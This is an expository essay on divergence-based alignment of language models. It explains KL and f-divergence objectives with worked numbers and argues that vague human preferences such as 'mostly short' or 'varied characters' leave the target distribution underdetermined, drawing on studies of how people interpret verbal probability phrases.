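# Vague human preferences and the missing target distribution in divergence-based alignment

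## What is a divergence objective, and why does it need a target distribution?

Divergence-based alignment is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves. The methods treat the model as a probability distribution over texts and train it to reduce the difference between that distribution and a target distribution, which represents the behaviour people want. Someone has to supply this target, and people who use language models seldom do. They ask for replies that are "mostly" short, stories that vary, or a formal tone "by default", and many distributions fit each of those requests.

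Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. These probabilities determine how often each reply would come up if somebody ran the same prompt many times. One birthday greeting might appear in 3% of runs, another in 1%, and a string of random letters almost never. Training starts from a *base model*, written a, which developers have already trained to predict large amounts of text. The *policy*, π, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained. It starts out identical to the base model and changes during training. The *target distribution*, p, gives each text the probability it should have.

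### The arithmetic of a divergence

A *divergence* D(π‖p) is a number that measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are equal and otherwise positive. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all texts x:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / p(x)]

KL(π‖p) is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the policy π to its probability under the target p, averaged over texts drawn from the policy. The order of the arguments matters, so researchers call KL(π‖p) the *reverse* KL and KL(p‖π) the *forward* KL.

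A case with two outcomes shows the difference. Sort all replies into short and long, and suppose that the target has 80% short replies while the policy produces 50%. With natural logarithms,

KL(π‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223

KL(p‖π) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

The reverse KL averages over what the policy writes, while the forward KL averages over what the target would have it write. If the target ruled out long replies entirely, the forward KL would be ln 2, about 0.693, but the reverse KL would be infinite, because the policy would still put half its probability on replies to which the target gives none. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that standard language models give every text some probability, so the reverse KL cannot serve as a training objective for a target that forbids anything outright.

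Both directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences, which Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, put to work on language models. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and compute

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x))

with an extra term for any texts to which p gives zero probability. The ratio π(x)/p(x) averages to 1 under p, and a convex function's average is never below its value at the average, so the result cannot be negative. Different choices of f give different members of the family. The last column applies each to the example of short and long replies.

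| Divergence | f(t), where t = π(x)/p(x) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 0.193 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0.223 |
| Total variation | 0.5 × abs(1 − t) | 0.300 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | 0.101 |

### Two arguments, one of them missing

Every row of the table needs both the policy's 50% and the target's 80%. Without the target's figure, the expression has no value, just as a distance has none until both endpoints are given. It also has no minimum, because a divergence is smallest when the policy matches the target distribution p.

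The gradient, which tells the training algorithm which way to move the policy, goes too. Write q for the policy's share of short replies and s for the target's. The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to q is

ln[q/(1−q)] − ln[s/(1−s)]

At q = 0.5 the first term is zero. If s is 0.8, the derivative is about −1.39, so training raises the share of short replies. With s at 0.3, it is about +0.85 and training lowers that share. The direction of training therefore can't be determined without s.

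Go and colleagues prove the general version, in which f′ is the derivative of f and E the average over texts that the policy produces:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E[ f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ log π(x) ]

A training step draws a batch of texts from the policy, computes the ratio π(x)/p(x) for each, and uses minus f′ of that ratio as a reward. For the forward KL, the reward is p(x)/π(x), which is large for texts that are much more probable under the target than under the policy. The algorithm doesn't need samples from p, but it must be able to compute p(x) for any text the policy writes, at least up to a constant that it can estimate during training. When replies depend on a prompt, the method also needs a rule that assigns a target to each prompt, which for a public chatbot means any prompt a user might type.

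A method that minimises the divergence from a target distribution cannot start without that distribution, but researchers disagree over whether alignment needs one at all.

### Modelling and inference

Describing a target distribution and training a model to match it are separate tasks. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) first derived a formula that scores any text under the target. These scores determine how much likelier one text should be than another, but the formula gives no way to produce new texts. They then trained a policy to approximate the distribution that the formula defines. One reason they gave for separating the steps is that it makes problems easier to locate. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) extended this view to reinforcement learning from human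 feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements. They showed that RLHF also approximates a target distribution, even though its developers state only a reward and a penalty.

Defining the target distribution is usually called *modelling*, and producing text that follows it is called *inference*. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose a team wants inoffensive text and defines the target as the base model's output minus everything that contains a curse word. It can sample from that target without any training, by drawing texts from the base model and throwing away the ones with curses. If the remaining texts are still offensive, the modelling is at fault, because the samples came from exactly the target the team defined, and training towards the same target won't help.

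In an exchange with readers about this work, Korbak said that modelling was more neglected than inference, and that the target was "rarely even considered as something that can be written down and analysed". He expected inference to improve anyway because it is a generic research problem, whereas designing good targets can be specific to alignment.

The complaint now applies less to mathematics. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explicit target for theorem proving in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs by machine. The target includes only correct proofs, in the proportions in which the base model produces them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) instead sets a target in which all correct answers are equally probable. This line of work relies on a program to determine which answers are correct, and no such program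 exists for a preference like "be varied". Even with that program, researchers still had to choose how often each correct answer should appear.

### Preferences about one text and preferences about many

The target distribution has to express different things for different kinds of preference, and Go and colleagues distinguish three. A binary preference is a yes-or-no condition on each text, such as containing no curse words. A scalar preference is a matter of degree, such as how helpful a reply is, and a reward model trained to predict human judgements gives each reply a score. A distributional preference applies to the outputs as a whole, such as that half the people mentioned in them should be women and half men.

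Binary and scalar preferences are *pointwise*, meaning that a judge can apply them to a single text. The contrast between pointwise and distributional conditions comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose example combines the two by requiring every output to be about sports and 50% of the outputs to mention a female character. A judge who reads one report of a tennis match between two women can confirm that it is about sports, but not whether the 50% condition is met, because that condition applies to the outputs as a group.

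This is also why ordinary reward maximisation cannot enforce such a preference. The reward scores each text separately. If a text earns a point for mentioning a woman, the best policy mentions one in 100% of its outputs, and if it earns nothing, the reward does not move the policy from its starting point. A fixed score per text cannot make 50% better than both 40% and 60%, but a condition on an average over outputs (a *moment constraint*) can.

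A distributional preference can concern an average score instead of a proportion. In one experiment, Go and colleagues used "regard", a classifier's score for how favourably a sentence speaks of a group. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote sentences about Muslims that averaged 0.385. The researchers set the target average at 0.568, the average for Christians, and training raised the score for Muslims from 68% to about 80% of that target. They had a numerical target because they had chosen which group to use as the standard. "Mostly short" is also a distributional preference, but it doesn't specify a number.

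### Why a better divergence does not help

Much of the technical literature concerns which divergence to minimise, but a good choice of divergence cannot make up for a vague target. For the usual divergences, D_f(π‖p) is zero only when π and p are the same distribution. If the policy is flexible enough to represent p, all of these divergences therefore have their minimum at p. In the running example, a policy with 80% short replies scores zero in every row of the table, so choosing a different divergence does not settle whether "mostly" meant 80% or 95%.

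The divergences do differ in how they move the policy toward the target. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* analyzes this for a target that makes all correct answers equally probable. Both directions of the KL reach their minimum at this target, but the gradient of the reverse KL weights each answer by its current probability under the policy, so an answer the policy almost never gives has almost no effect on the gradient. The method uses the forward KL because it avoids this problem.

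Minimising the forward and reverse KL also leads to different policies when the policy cannot represent the target, as is usual with real models. Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly, with 27 possible sequences of three tokens. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, and the target is the base model's own distribution over the nine valid sequences. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. Minimising the forward KL gave a policy that spread its probability widely and produced valid sequences only about 39% of the time. For the reverse KL, he had to use a softened target that gives invalid sequences some probability. As he reduced that probability, the policy's output became almost always valid but almost entirely repetitive, until the policy put 99.6% of its probability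 on the single sequence 0, 0, 0.

Kruszewski and colleagues describe the same contrast as *mode-seeking* (reverse KL) against *mass-covering* (forward KL). The reverse KL mainly penalises a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, while the forward KL mainly penalises it for missing outputs that are likely under the target. Their method can be set between the two. On the Lean problems, settings near the forward KL gave the best chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, and settings near the reverse KL gave the best chance on a single attempt.

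Go and colleagues found similar trade-offs across a range of tasks, and the differences persisted as they scaled the model from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested a policy with the same architecture as the target, which could in principle match it. The reverse-KL policy lost variety early in training and then recovered, as expected if the divergences share a minimum. But training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. The forward-KL policy still lagged well behind, apparently because its rewards are so noisy.

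The choice of divergence matters, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has neglected it by continuing to use the reverse KL while models lose variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute that loss to the target instead. They show that in common settings the reward, the base model and the penalty together define a target concentrated on a few outputs, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would lack variety. Their remedy is to change the rewards so that they define a broader target. This point is more important for anyone starting from a vague preference, because the divergence governs how a policy misses its target, but someone still has to specify the target.

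### The user's goal as a distribution

The same structure appears in methods that leave the model's weights alone and work only on how it generates text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey these methods and begin with a general statement of what a user wants. They assume that the user has a measure of *acceptability*, A(S), for any set S of outputs. Scoring sets allows the measure to reward variety among several summaries as well as the quality of each. Normalising the scores, so that they add up to 1, gives the target distribution:

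q*(S) ∝ A(S)

The ideal generator g is then the one whose output distribution is closest to q* under some measure of distance d, or argmin d(q*, g).

If three candidate outputs have acceptability scores of 3, 1 and 0, their target probabilities would be 75%, 25% and 0%. This conversion assumes that an output should appear in proportion to how good it is. But someone who finds one summary three times as good as another may well want the better one every time, and someone else may want to see both equally often.

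Welleck and colleagues concede that, in practice, "we typically do not know how to measure the user's acceptability", and the same goes for the user's notion of closeness. The two arguments of the ideal objective that concern the user, q* and d, are therefore usually unknown. The generation methods in the survey optimise stand-ins for acceptability, the simplest being the probability that the language model itself assigns to a text.

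## How much of a distribution does a stated preference fix?

Suppose someone using a language model to write short stories adds the instruction "the characters in these stories should be varied, mostly adults". "Varied" and "mostly adults" are both distributional preferences. To turn them into a target distribution, an engineer would have to settle several things the writer left out.

The most obvious omission is the exact proportion meant by "mostly". The word surely means more than half and probably means less than all, but 60%, 80% and 95% would all fit.

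Characters can only be varied with respect to some feature, and the writer who asked for "varied" characters may have had age, occupation, nationality, temperament or name in mind. A hundred characters from forty countries vary in nationality even if they are all detectives.

The engineer also has to divide the feature into categories. If she sorts ages into children and adults, a collection in which every adult is 34 still fills both categories. If she sorts them by decade, the same collection leaves most categories empty. Some cases will be borderline, such as a seventeen-year-old, or a three-hundred-year-old elf who looks twelve.

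Someone must also decide whether to measure the share of adults across all characters or average it over stories. Suppose nine of ten stories have a single adult character and the tenth has eleven children. Adults make up 45% of the twenty characters, but their average share per story is 90%. It is also unclear whether "mostly" applies to every batch of stories or only to the long run. If each story has one character, and the model makes that character an adult with probability 0.8, independently each time, about 3% of batches of ten will contain five adults or fewer. Such independent draws cannot guarantee a majority of adults in every batch, even if that is what the writer wants.

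Finally, the engineer needs to know how much weight to give the instruction relative to the writer's other wishes. A story about a nursery school, for example, may read strangely if 80% of its characters are adults. The two halves of the instruction also trade off, because the larger the share of adults that "mostly" stands for, the less room remains for variety between the two age groups. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1 bit when adults and children are equally common, 0.72 bits when 80% of characters are adults and 0.29 bits when 95% are.

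### Counting the free numbers

A distribution over n outcomes has n − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. Sort the characters into six kinds: girls, boys, younger women, younger men, older women and older men. Five numbers then fix the distribution. If the writer says that exactly 80% of the characters should be adults, that gives one equation:

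p(younger women) + p(younger men) + p(older women) + p(older men) = 0.8

Four free numbers remain. Requiring that half of all characters be female reduces them to three. Also requiring that 20% be children still leaves three, because that requirement only restates the first equation.

An exact requirement on an average therefore removes at most one free number, except at the extremes. "No children" sets the combined share of girls and boys to zero, and since probabilities cannot be negative, each share must be zero, which removes two numbers. A ban on insults likewise sets the probability of every text that contains one to zero, so a pointwise prohibition can remove an enormous number of unknowns. It leaves the shares of the permitted texts undetermined.

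"Mostly adults" is weaker than any of these because it is an inequality, requiring only that the share of adults exceed 50%. That rules out many distributions, but all five numbers can still change. The distributions that remain form the *admissible set*, which contains every target distribution compatible with what the person has said. "Varied" might exclude distributions in which all characters are of one kind, but it's hard to say what else it excludes.

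If a model chooses from 50,000 tokens at each step, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and specifying a distribution over them takes that many numbers, minus one. A writer who supplied a thousand exact percentages would still leave almost all of those numbers undetermined.

This count exaggerates the practical problem in one way, because the writer doesn't care about most of the missing numbers, such as how often a story begins with "The" instead of "A". But the objective still needs a value for each of them, and the writer's indifference doesn't determine one.

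### What numbers people attach to the words

Psychologists have studied the number behind "mostly" more closely than the other gaps in a stated preference, although usually with words for the probability of an event. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected estimates from 188 people for 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11. If the two phrases were symmetric around 0.5, the second figure would have been 0.21.

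In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz brought together 20 studies of 52 expressions, with students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers among the respondents. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and both "never" and "impossible" 1%. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. The frequency words "often" and "frequent", with their modifiers, had about the same averages as the probability words "likely" and "probable". This gives some reason to apply the results to "mostly" and "usually", though "usually" can also state a default with exceptions instead of a proportion.

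Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, also found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, got highly consistent results whether they asked people to turn words into numbers or numbers into words. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough that someone might draw up a standard code, except for "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

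All this concerns averages, though, and groups can agree on average while their members disagree widely. If half of every group took "mostly" to mean 60% and the other half took it to mean 90%, every group would average 75%. A model trained to match that average would be off by 15 points for every user.

People differ widely in the probabilities they attach to the same phrase. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The post *vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise based on a 1961 case in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. Participants asked what probability this meant gave answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

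In 2026, Kucharski published *CAPphrase*, a data set of responses from more than 5,000 people to an online quiz. The largest open data set that Kucharski had found before had about a hundred respondents. Each person compared ten pairs of phrases, including one pair that appeared twice to check consistency, and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. In the accompanying essay, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that "realistic possibility" had the highest variance of all the phrases, even though British intelligence officially defines it as 40–50%. Respondents split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. They chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical.

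Disagreement between people is harder to handle because each person may not have a definite number in mind either. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) tested the idea that a word covers a range of probabilities and fits some of them better than others. The paper represented this with a *membership function*, which gives each probability a value between 0 (the word does not apply) and 1 (it definitely applies). For "mostly", the function might be 0 at 40%, rise to 1 at about 75%, and fall again near 100%. To draw such a curve for one person, the researchers showed them pairs of spinners, like wheels of fortune with sectors of different sizes, and asked which one the phrase described better and by how much. The curves correctly predicted the same person's answers when they were asked to compare how well two phrases described one spinner.

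Wallsten and Budescu (1995) report in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that when people named the lowest and highest probability a phrase could stand for, the median range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 for "possible". So a single person may accept "possible" for more than half the scale. The curves also differed between people in both shape and position. For "very good chance", 44% of the curves rose all the way to the top of the scale, while another 44% peaked below it.

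### The same word in different settings

Context changes these meanings further. In one experiment in the review, weather forecasters read "chance" as 0.39 on average when it described the probability that a twisted ankle was sprained and not broken, which is common, and as 0.18 when it described life-threatening effects of a flu injection, which are rare. Their employer had restricted "chance" in rain forecasts to probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Years of using this definition had not fixed the word's meaning outside the weather, and Wallsten and Budescu conclude that nobody can legislate meanings.

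The severity of the outcome also matters, although the evidence is less clear. One team found that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the medical outcome was more severe. But severe illnesses are also rarer, so the effects of severity and frequency were hard to separate. A study of cancer patients also found similar readings for death and for illness as side effects. Ulmer and colleagues cite later experiments that controlled for frequency and still found an effect of severity. In one, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

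By analogy, "mostly adults" may mean a higher share in a collection of office stories than in one about summer camps, because readers expect different proportions. In the studies that Wallsten and Budescu review, people disagreed more about what number most expressions meant when they read them in a specific context than when they read them alone, probably because they also interpreted the context differently. Listeners also tended to assign values closer to 0.5 than the speaker had intended. If that holds for instructions, a writer who says "mostly" and means 90% will tend to get less than 90%.

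### What people mean by "varied"

There is no agreed scale on which to place answers when the stated preference is for "varied" ones. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who had used language models for open-ended tasks (ten doctoral students, two industry scientists and one faculty member). They asked when it mattered that a model gives different answers to the same prompt, how the participants examined many outputs at once, and what they took a "distribution" of texts to be. They also demonstrated an early version of their tool for displaying many outputs as one graph.

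Participants often talked about "the distribution", "diversity" and "similarity", but they had no shared way to measure them. They judged by reading outputs, which one participant called an "impression test", and the number they needed to read ranged from a handful to hundreds. One participant asked for stories about a boy and his pet and received many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and she did not know whether to call the stories similar.

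The interviews also bear on which outputs to count. Participants cared about how much the answers to one prompt varied, and when they revised a prompt, they also wanted to know whether the change in output was real or just noise. Some tasks called for variety and others for consistency, but consistency did not have to mean identical texts. One participant wanted the meaning to stay fixed while the style and phrasing could change. Participants thought about statistical ideas such as typical outputs, spread and outliers, but they first had to decide which features of the text mattered.

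The study recruited thirteen people through personal contacts, most of them doctoral students, so it cannot show how common these views are. The participants work with model outputs professionally, so the average user is unlikely to have a more exact idea of variety than they did.

Researchers define variety differently when they measure it. In a later experiment, Reif and colleagues showed people two sets of outputs and treated the set produced at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, as the more diverse one. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, counted how many of ten answers to a prompt were different enough that someone who had read one would benefit from seeing another. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story. That is sensible for someone who wants new plots, but a writer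 who asked for varied characters may care about the difference between those two stories.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, a set of 1,100 prompts for testing the variety of model answers, does not establish how much variety users want. A prompt that asks the model to roll a twenty-sided die clearly calls for different answers, but the need is less clear for "What's the best car to get in 2023?" Eight of the researchers answered that question and named eight different cars, while all five of the answers they print from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, recommended the same Toyota. But any one of the eight people would probably repeat their own choice if asked again. The wording of the question does not determine whether the model should answer like one person or like a group.

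The scoring rule used by Zhang and colleagues requires an assumption about how much variety people want. It includes a "patience" value, the probability that a user who has just read one answer will ask for another, which they set at 0.8. At that value, a user would read five answers on average if nothing else stopped them. At a patience of zero, only the quality of the first answer counts, and larger models did better in the two model families the researchers compared. As patience rose, the larger models scored less well relative to smaller ones whose answers were more varied. The ranking of the models therefore depends partly on the assumed patience.

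### Why a speaker may prefer the vague word

Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers can rarely calculate an exact probability, so a vague word may be an accurate report of what they think rather than careless speech. The writer may likewise have no precise share of adults in mind. In that case, "mostly" expresses everything she has decided, and "83%" would imply a decision she never made.

Stating a preference as a number does not necessarily remove the vagueness, because people commonly use round figures as approximations. More than half of the percentages in Kucharski's data were multiples of ten, and one person in five rounded every answer. If a writer says "80%" but has never thought about the share, an engineer should not assume that 78% would disappoint her.

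Speakers and listeners have conflicting preferences. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to express it in numbers and receive it in words. The writer is in the speaker's position, and the engineer, who has to put a number into the objective, is in the listener's. Decision theorists have traditionally sided with the listener, arguing that important matters need numbers. Experiments only partly support them. In tasks where people revised an opinion in light of new evidence, their judgements were about as good in words as in numbers.

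A vague instruction works between people partly because the listener can use common sense and ask a question when something looks wrong. Neither is available to a training objective, so "mostly" can be a reasonable thing to say to a person and still be too vague to define a target distribution.

### A hidden number and a number that does not exist

How an engineer should handle a missing number depends on whether the writer has one. Suppose her publisher's contract requires 80% adult characters, and she says "mostly" because it is shorter. The engineer can then find the number by asking. Even if she could only answer "too low" or "too high", five questions would narrow the range from between 50% and 100% to less than two percentage points, because each answer halves it.

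Now suppose that the writer has never thought about the share. She will reject 40% and accept 80%, but she has no settled view about where the acceptable range begins. She might settle on 65% if the engineer starts at 55% and works up, but on 85% if he starts at 100% and works down. The figure would depend on the procedure as much as on her. Asking the question helps her form a preference, which may be useful, but the engineer should not mistake her answer for a preference she already had.

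*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the second case some philosophical support. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. It also argues that preferences can be incomplete, so that a person neither prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them. If the writer is indifferent between 70% and 90% adults, a slightly better set of stories at 70% should make her prefer 70%. If she has no preference because variety and realism favor different options, the same improvement may leave her undecided. The paper's example is a choice between political freedom and material security, which matters far more than the ages of fictional characters. It is more likely that the writer has never considered the ages.

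When someone gives 75% on one occasion and 85% on another, the difference could be error around a fixed number or a sign that there isn't one, and Wallsten and Budescu acknowledge that such data cannot separate the two. The membership curves are better evidence. They rest on judgements that stay stable over time but still cover a wide range, which shows that the words are vague even to the people who use them. The curves don't show what a speaker wants on a given occasion, though, because someone with an exact figure in mind can still choose a vague word.

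If there is a hidden number behind the preference, the engineer can describe her uncertainty with a probability distribution over the possible values, perhaps with 50% on 80, and update it as answers come in. If there is no number, those probabilities can't be right or wrong. Wallsten and Budescu therefore object to representing every kind of vagueness as a probability distribution over probabilities. A membership function avoids this problem because it records how well each value fits the word, not how likely it is to be the true one. Several values can fit perfectly, so the degrees of fit need not add up to 1.

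A membership function is still not a target. Wallsten and Budescu consider it reasonable to assume that people keep their opinions vague for as long as they can and narrow them to a point only when a task requires it. In their words, "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". A trained policy cannot act imprecisely either, because once training ends it makes some definite proportion of its characters adults, whether or not the writer had a proportion in mind.

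## What happens to the objective when many targets fit the same instruction?

A divergence objective can lack a usable target in several ways. If nobody has supplied a target distribution, D(π‖p) has no value. If an instruction fits many distributions, D(π‖p) has a different value for each, and the ranking of two policies may reverse depending on which distribution is used. If people disagree about which outcomes to count, they cannot yet write down any candidate distribution. Asking people for a percentage helps only if they agree on what it is a percentage of, so it matters which of these problems is present.

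Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give "mostly short answers". After some questioning, its engineer concludes that any share of short answers from 60% to 95% would fit the request. This range is her admissible set. She can choose between two trained policies, A, which gives 65% short answers, and B, which gives 90%. Both do what the company asked.

### Which outcomes to count

"Short answer", like "adult character", needs a cutoff. A policy that keeps 65% of its answers under 50 words might keep 88% under 100 words. Two managers can therefore agree that 80% of answers should be short and still want different distributions, because one means under 50 words and the other means under 100.

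Go and colleagues define their divergences over a set of texts, so the formula has an outcome space. The difficulty is in sorting those texts into the kinds that people care about. Suppose the target has 45% one-word answers, 45% short answers in full sentences and 10% long answers, while a policy produces 85%, 5% and 10%. If an engineer groups the one-word answers with the other short ones, the policy matches the target exactly and the divergence is zero. If she counts all three kinds separately, the reverse KL is 0.431. Splitting categories further can never lower the divergence, and here it shows that the policy mostly answers in one word.

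The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) retells an example by the philosopher Adam Elga in which the outcomes are even harder to list. A stranger pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. One rule for reasoning under ignorance is to make the probabilities as even as possible. This gives one half if the categories are "toothpaste" and "anything else", but one third if jellyfish have their own category. The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends the rule, replies that the choice of categories already encodes some of the evidence. Likewise, an engineer who sorts answers by word count has already made a judgement about what the company meant.

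In the rest of the example, "short" means under 50 words and every answer counts once.

### A ranking that reverses

For policy A and a target of 60% short answers,

KL(π‖p) = 0.65 ln(0.65/0.60) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.40) ≈ 0.005

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The same calculation for both policies, at both ends of the admissible set and in both directions of the KL, gives:

| Policy | Reverse KL, target 60% | Reverse KL, target 95% | Forward KL, target 60% | Forward KL, target 95% |
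|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (65% short) | 0.005 | 0.434 | 0.005 | 0.263 |
| B (90% short) | 0.226 | 0.021 | 0.311 | 0.017 |

Policy A is much closer to a target of 60%, and policy B is much closer to a target of 95%. Under the reverse KL, the ranking switches at a target of about 78.4%. Under the forward KL, it switches at about 79.4%, so the two directions rank the policies in opposite orders for a target of 79%. The company's instruction fits targets on both sides of these points, so it doesn't determine a ranking.

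The instruction doesn't determine the direction of training. For policy A, the derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the share of short answers is +0.21 if the target is 60% and −2.33 if it is 95%. For policy B, the derivatives are +1.79 and −0.75. Training towards 60% would therefore lower the share of short answers in both policies, and training towards 95% would raise it.

The divergence can also become infinite if the engineer extends the admissible set to include 100%. The reverse KL for policy B is 0.144 at a target of 99%, 0.367 at 99.9% and 0.596 at 99.99%. Each additional nine adds about 0.23, and at 100% the value is infinite because policy B still gives some long answers. Go and colleagues had this problem when they trained GPT-2 to use a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks", in every text. Their strict target gave zero probability to any text without the word,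 so they could neither train with the reverse KL nor measure it.

### Distance to the nearest admissible target

Instead of choosing one target, the engineer can put the whole set into the objective. The most lenient way to do so is to measure the distance to whichever admissible target is closest:

D_near(π) = min over admissible p of D(π‖p)

Researchers who train image classifiers already use a loss of this kind. A photograph labelled "cat" normally has a target of 100% cat. *Label smoothing* spreads a little of that probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the new target is 91% cat and 1% for each other class. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes *label relaxation*, which imposes no penalty on any prediction that gives at least 90% to cat, however it divides the rest. Any other prediction incurs a penalty equal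 to its smallest KL divergence from the set of predictions that meet this condition.

For the chatbot, the closest target to a policy with 50% short answers is 60%, at a reverse KL of 0.020. Policies A and B both score zero, as does every other policy between 60% and 95%, so the objective cannot rank them and has no gradient there. Where training ends then depends on where it began. A base model with 50% short answers moves up to 60% and stops, one with 99% moves down to 95%, and one with 62% doesn't move.

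*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) gives the formula for the nearest target when there are several classes. This target keeps the model's own proportions among the classes that the label leaves open. If a policy gives 50% short answers, 30% long lists and 20% long essays, the nearest target with 60% short answers has 24% lists and 16% essays, still a ratio of three to two. The paper also explains that minimising this loss over many examples amounts to choosing, from each set, the precise target that makes the total loss smallest. This can be sensible for an image classifier, because the other photographs provide evidence about which targets to choose. The company's instruction comes with no such evidence, so the base model's habits determine the choice. An engineer who deliberately picks the admissible target closest to the base model also relies on those habits, but she at least makes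 the choice explicit.

The nearest-target objective treats every point in the set as equally good. That is right if the company doesn't care whether it gets 60% or 95%. If it does care but hasn't worked out its preference, a zero loss doesn't show which policy the company would choose on reflection.

### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious engineer might instead judge each policy by the admissible target farthest from it:

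D_worst(π) = max over admissible p of D(π‖p)

For any policy, the divergence is a convex function of the target, so its largest value always occurs at one end of the range. As the policy's share q of short answers increases, it moves away from the 60% target and towards the 95% target. The best q is therefore the one at which the two distances are equal. Under the reverse KL, the terms that involve only q cancel, which leaves

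q ln(0.95/0.60) = (1 − q) ln(0.40/0.05)

so q ≈ 0.819. The divergence from either end is then about 0.111.

Under the forward KL, equal distances require

ln[q/(1−q)] = [H(0.60) − H(0.95)] / 0.35

where H(s) = −s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s) is the entropy of the target. The two entropies are 0.673 and 0.199, so q ≈ 0.795, at a distance of about 0.099 from each end.

When the target is fixed and the policy can represent it, the same policy minimizes both directions of the KL, but this is not true over a set of targets. The direction also changes which of the existing policies has the smaller worst case. It is policy B under the reverse KL (0.226 against 0.434) and policy A under the forward KL (0.263 against 0.311).

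Replacing the forward KL with *cross-entropy* (expected log loss) doesn't change the best policy for a single target, but it can when many targets fit the same instruction. The forward KL equals the cross-entropy between target and policy, −Σ p(x) log π(x), minus the target's entropy. For a fixed target, that entropy is constant, so Go and colleagues treat minimising the two quantities as equivalent. But the entropy varies across a set of admissible targets. For any policy with more than 50% short answers, the target with the largest cross-entropy is the one with 60% short answers, because it includes the most long answers, to which the policy assigns lower probability. The worst-case cross-entropy is therefore smallest when the policy gives exactly 60% short answers, almost 20 percentage points below the share that minimises the worst-case forward KL.

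*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) presents worst-case log loss as a principle for prediction when observations do not determine a single distribution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) starts from worst-case forward KL, points out that it grows without bound as the smallest predicted probability approaches zero, and adopts worst-case log loss instead. But log loss also grows without bound in that case, so the switch does not solve the problem.

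Worst-case targets are stranger when the outcomes are whole texts than when they are class labels. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) uses the statement "at least 70% probability of cat" to define a set of targets. The worst-case target in that set puts the unassigned 30% on the class that the model considers least probable. If "mostly short" is the only restriction on a chatbot, the least probable long answer may be a page of random letters, and a target that puts 40% of its probability there is still admissible. If texts have a maximum length, the policy with the smallest worst-case log loss is the admissible distribution with the highest entropy, which would write random strings, 60% of them short. The company would never accept this policy, but it is the result when the company's instruction is the only restriction on the admissible set.

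Even with a more sensible set of targets, the worst-case rule bases the result only on the ends of the range. A target of 95% affects the result just as much even if only one manager in a thousand would read "mostly" that way.

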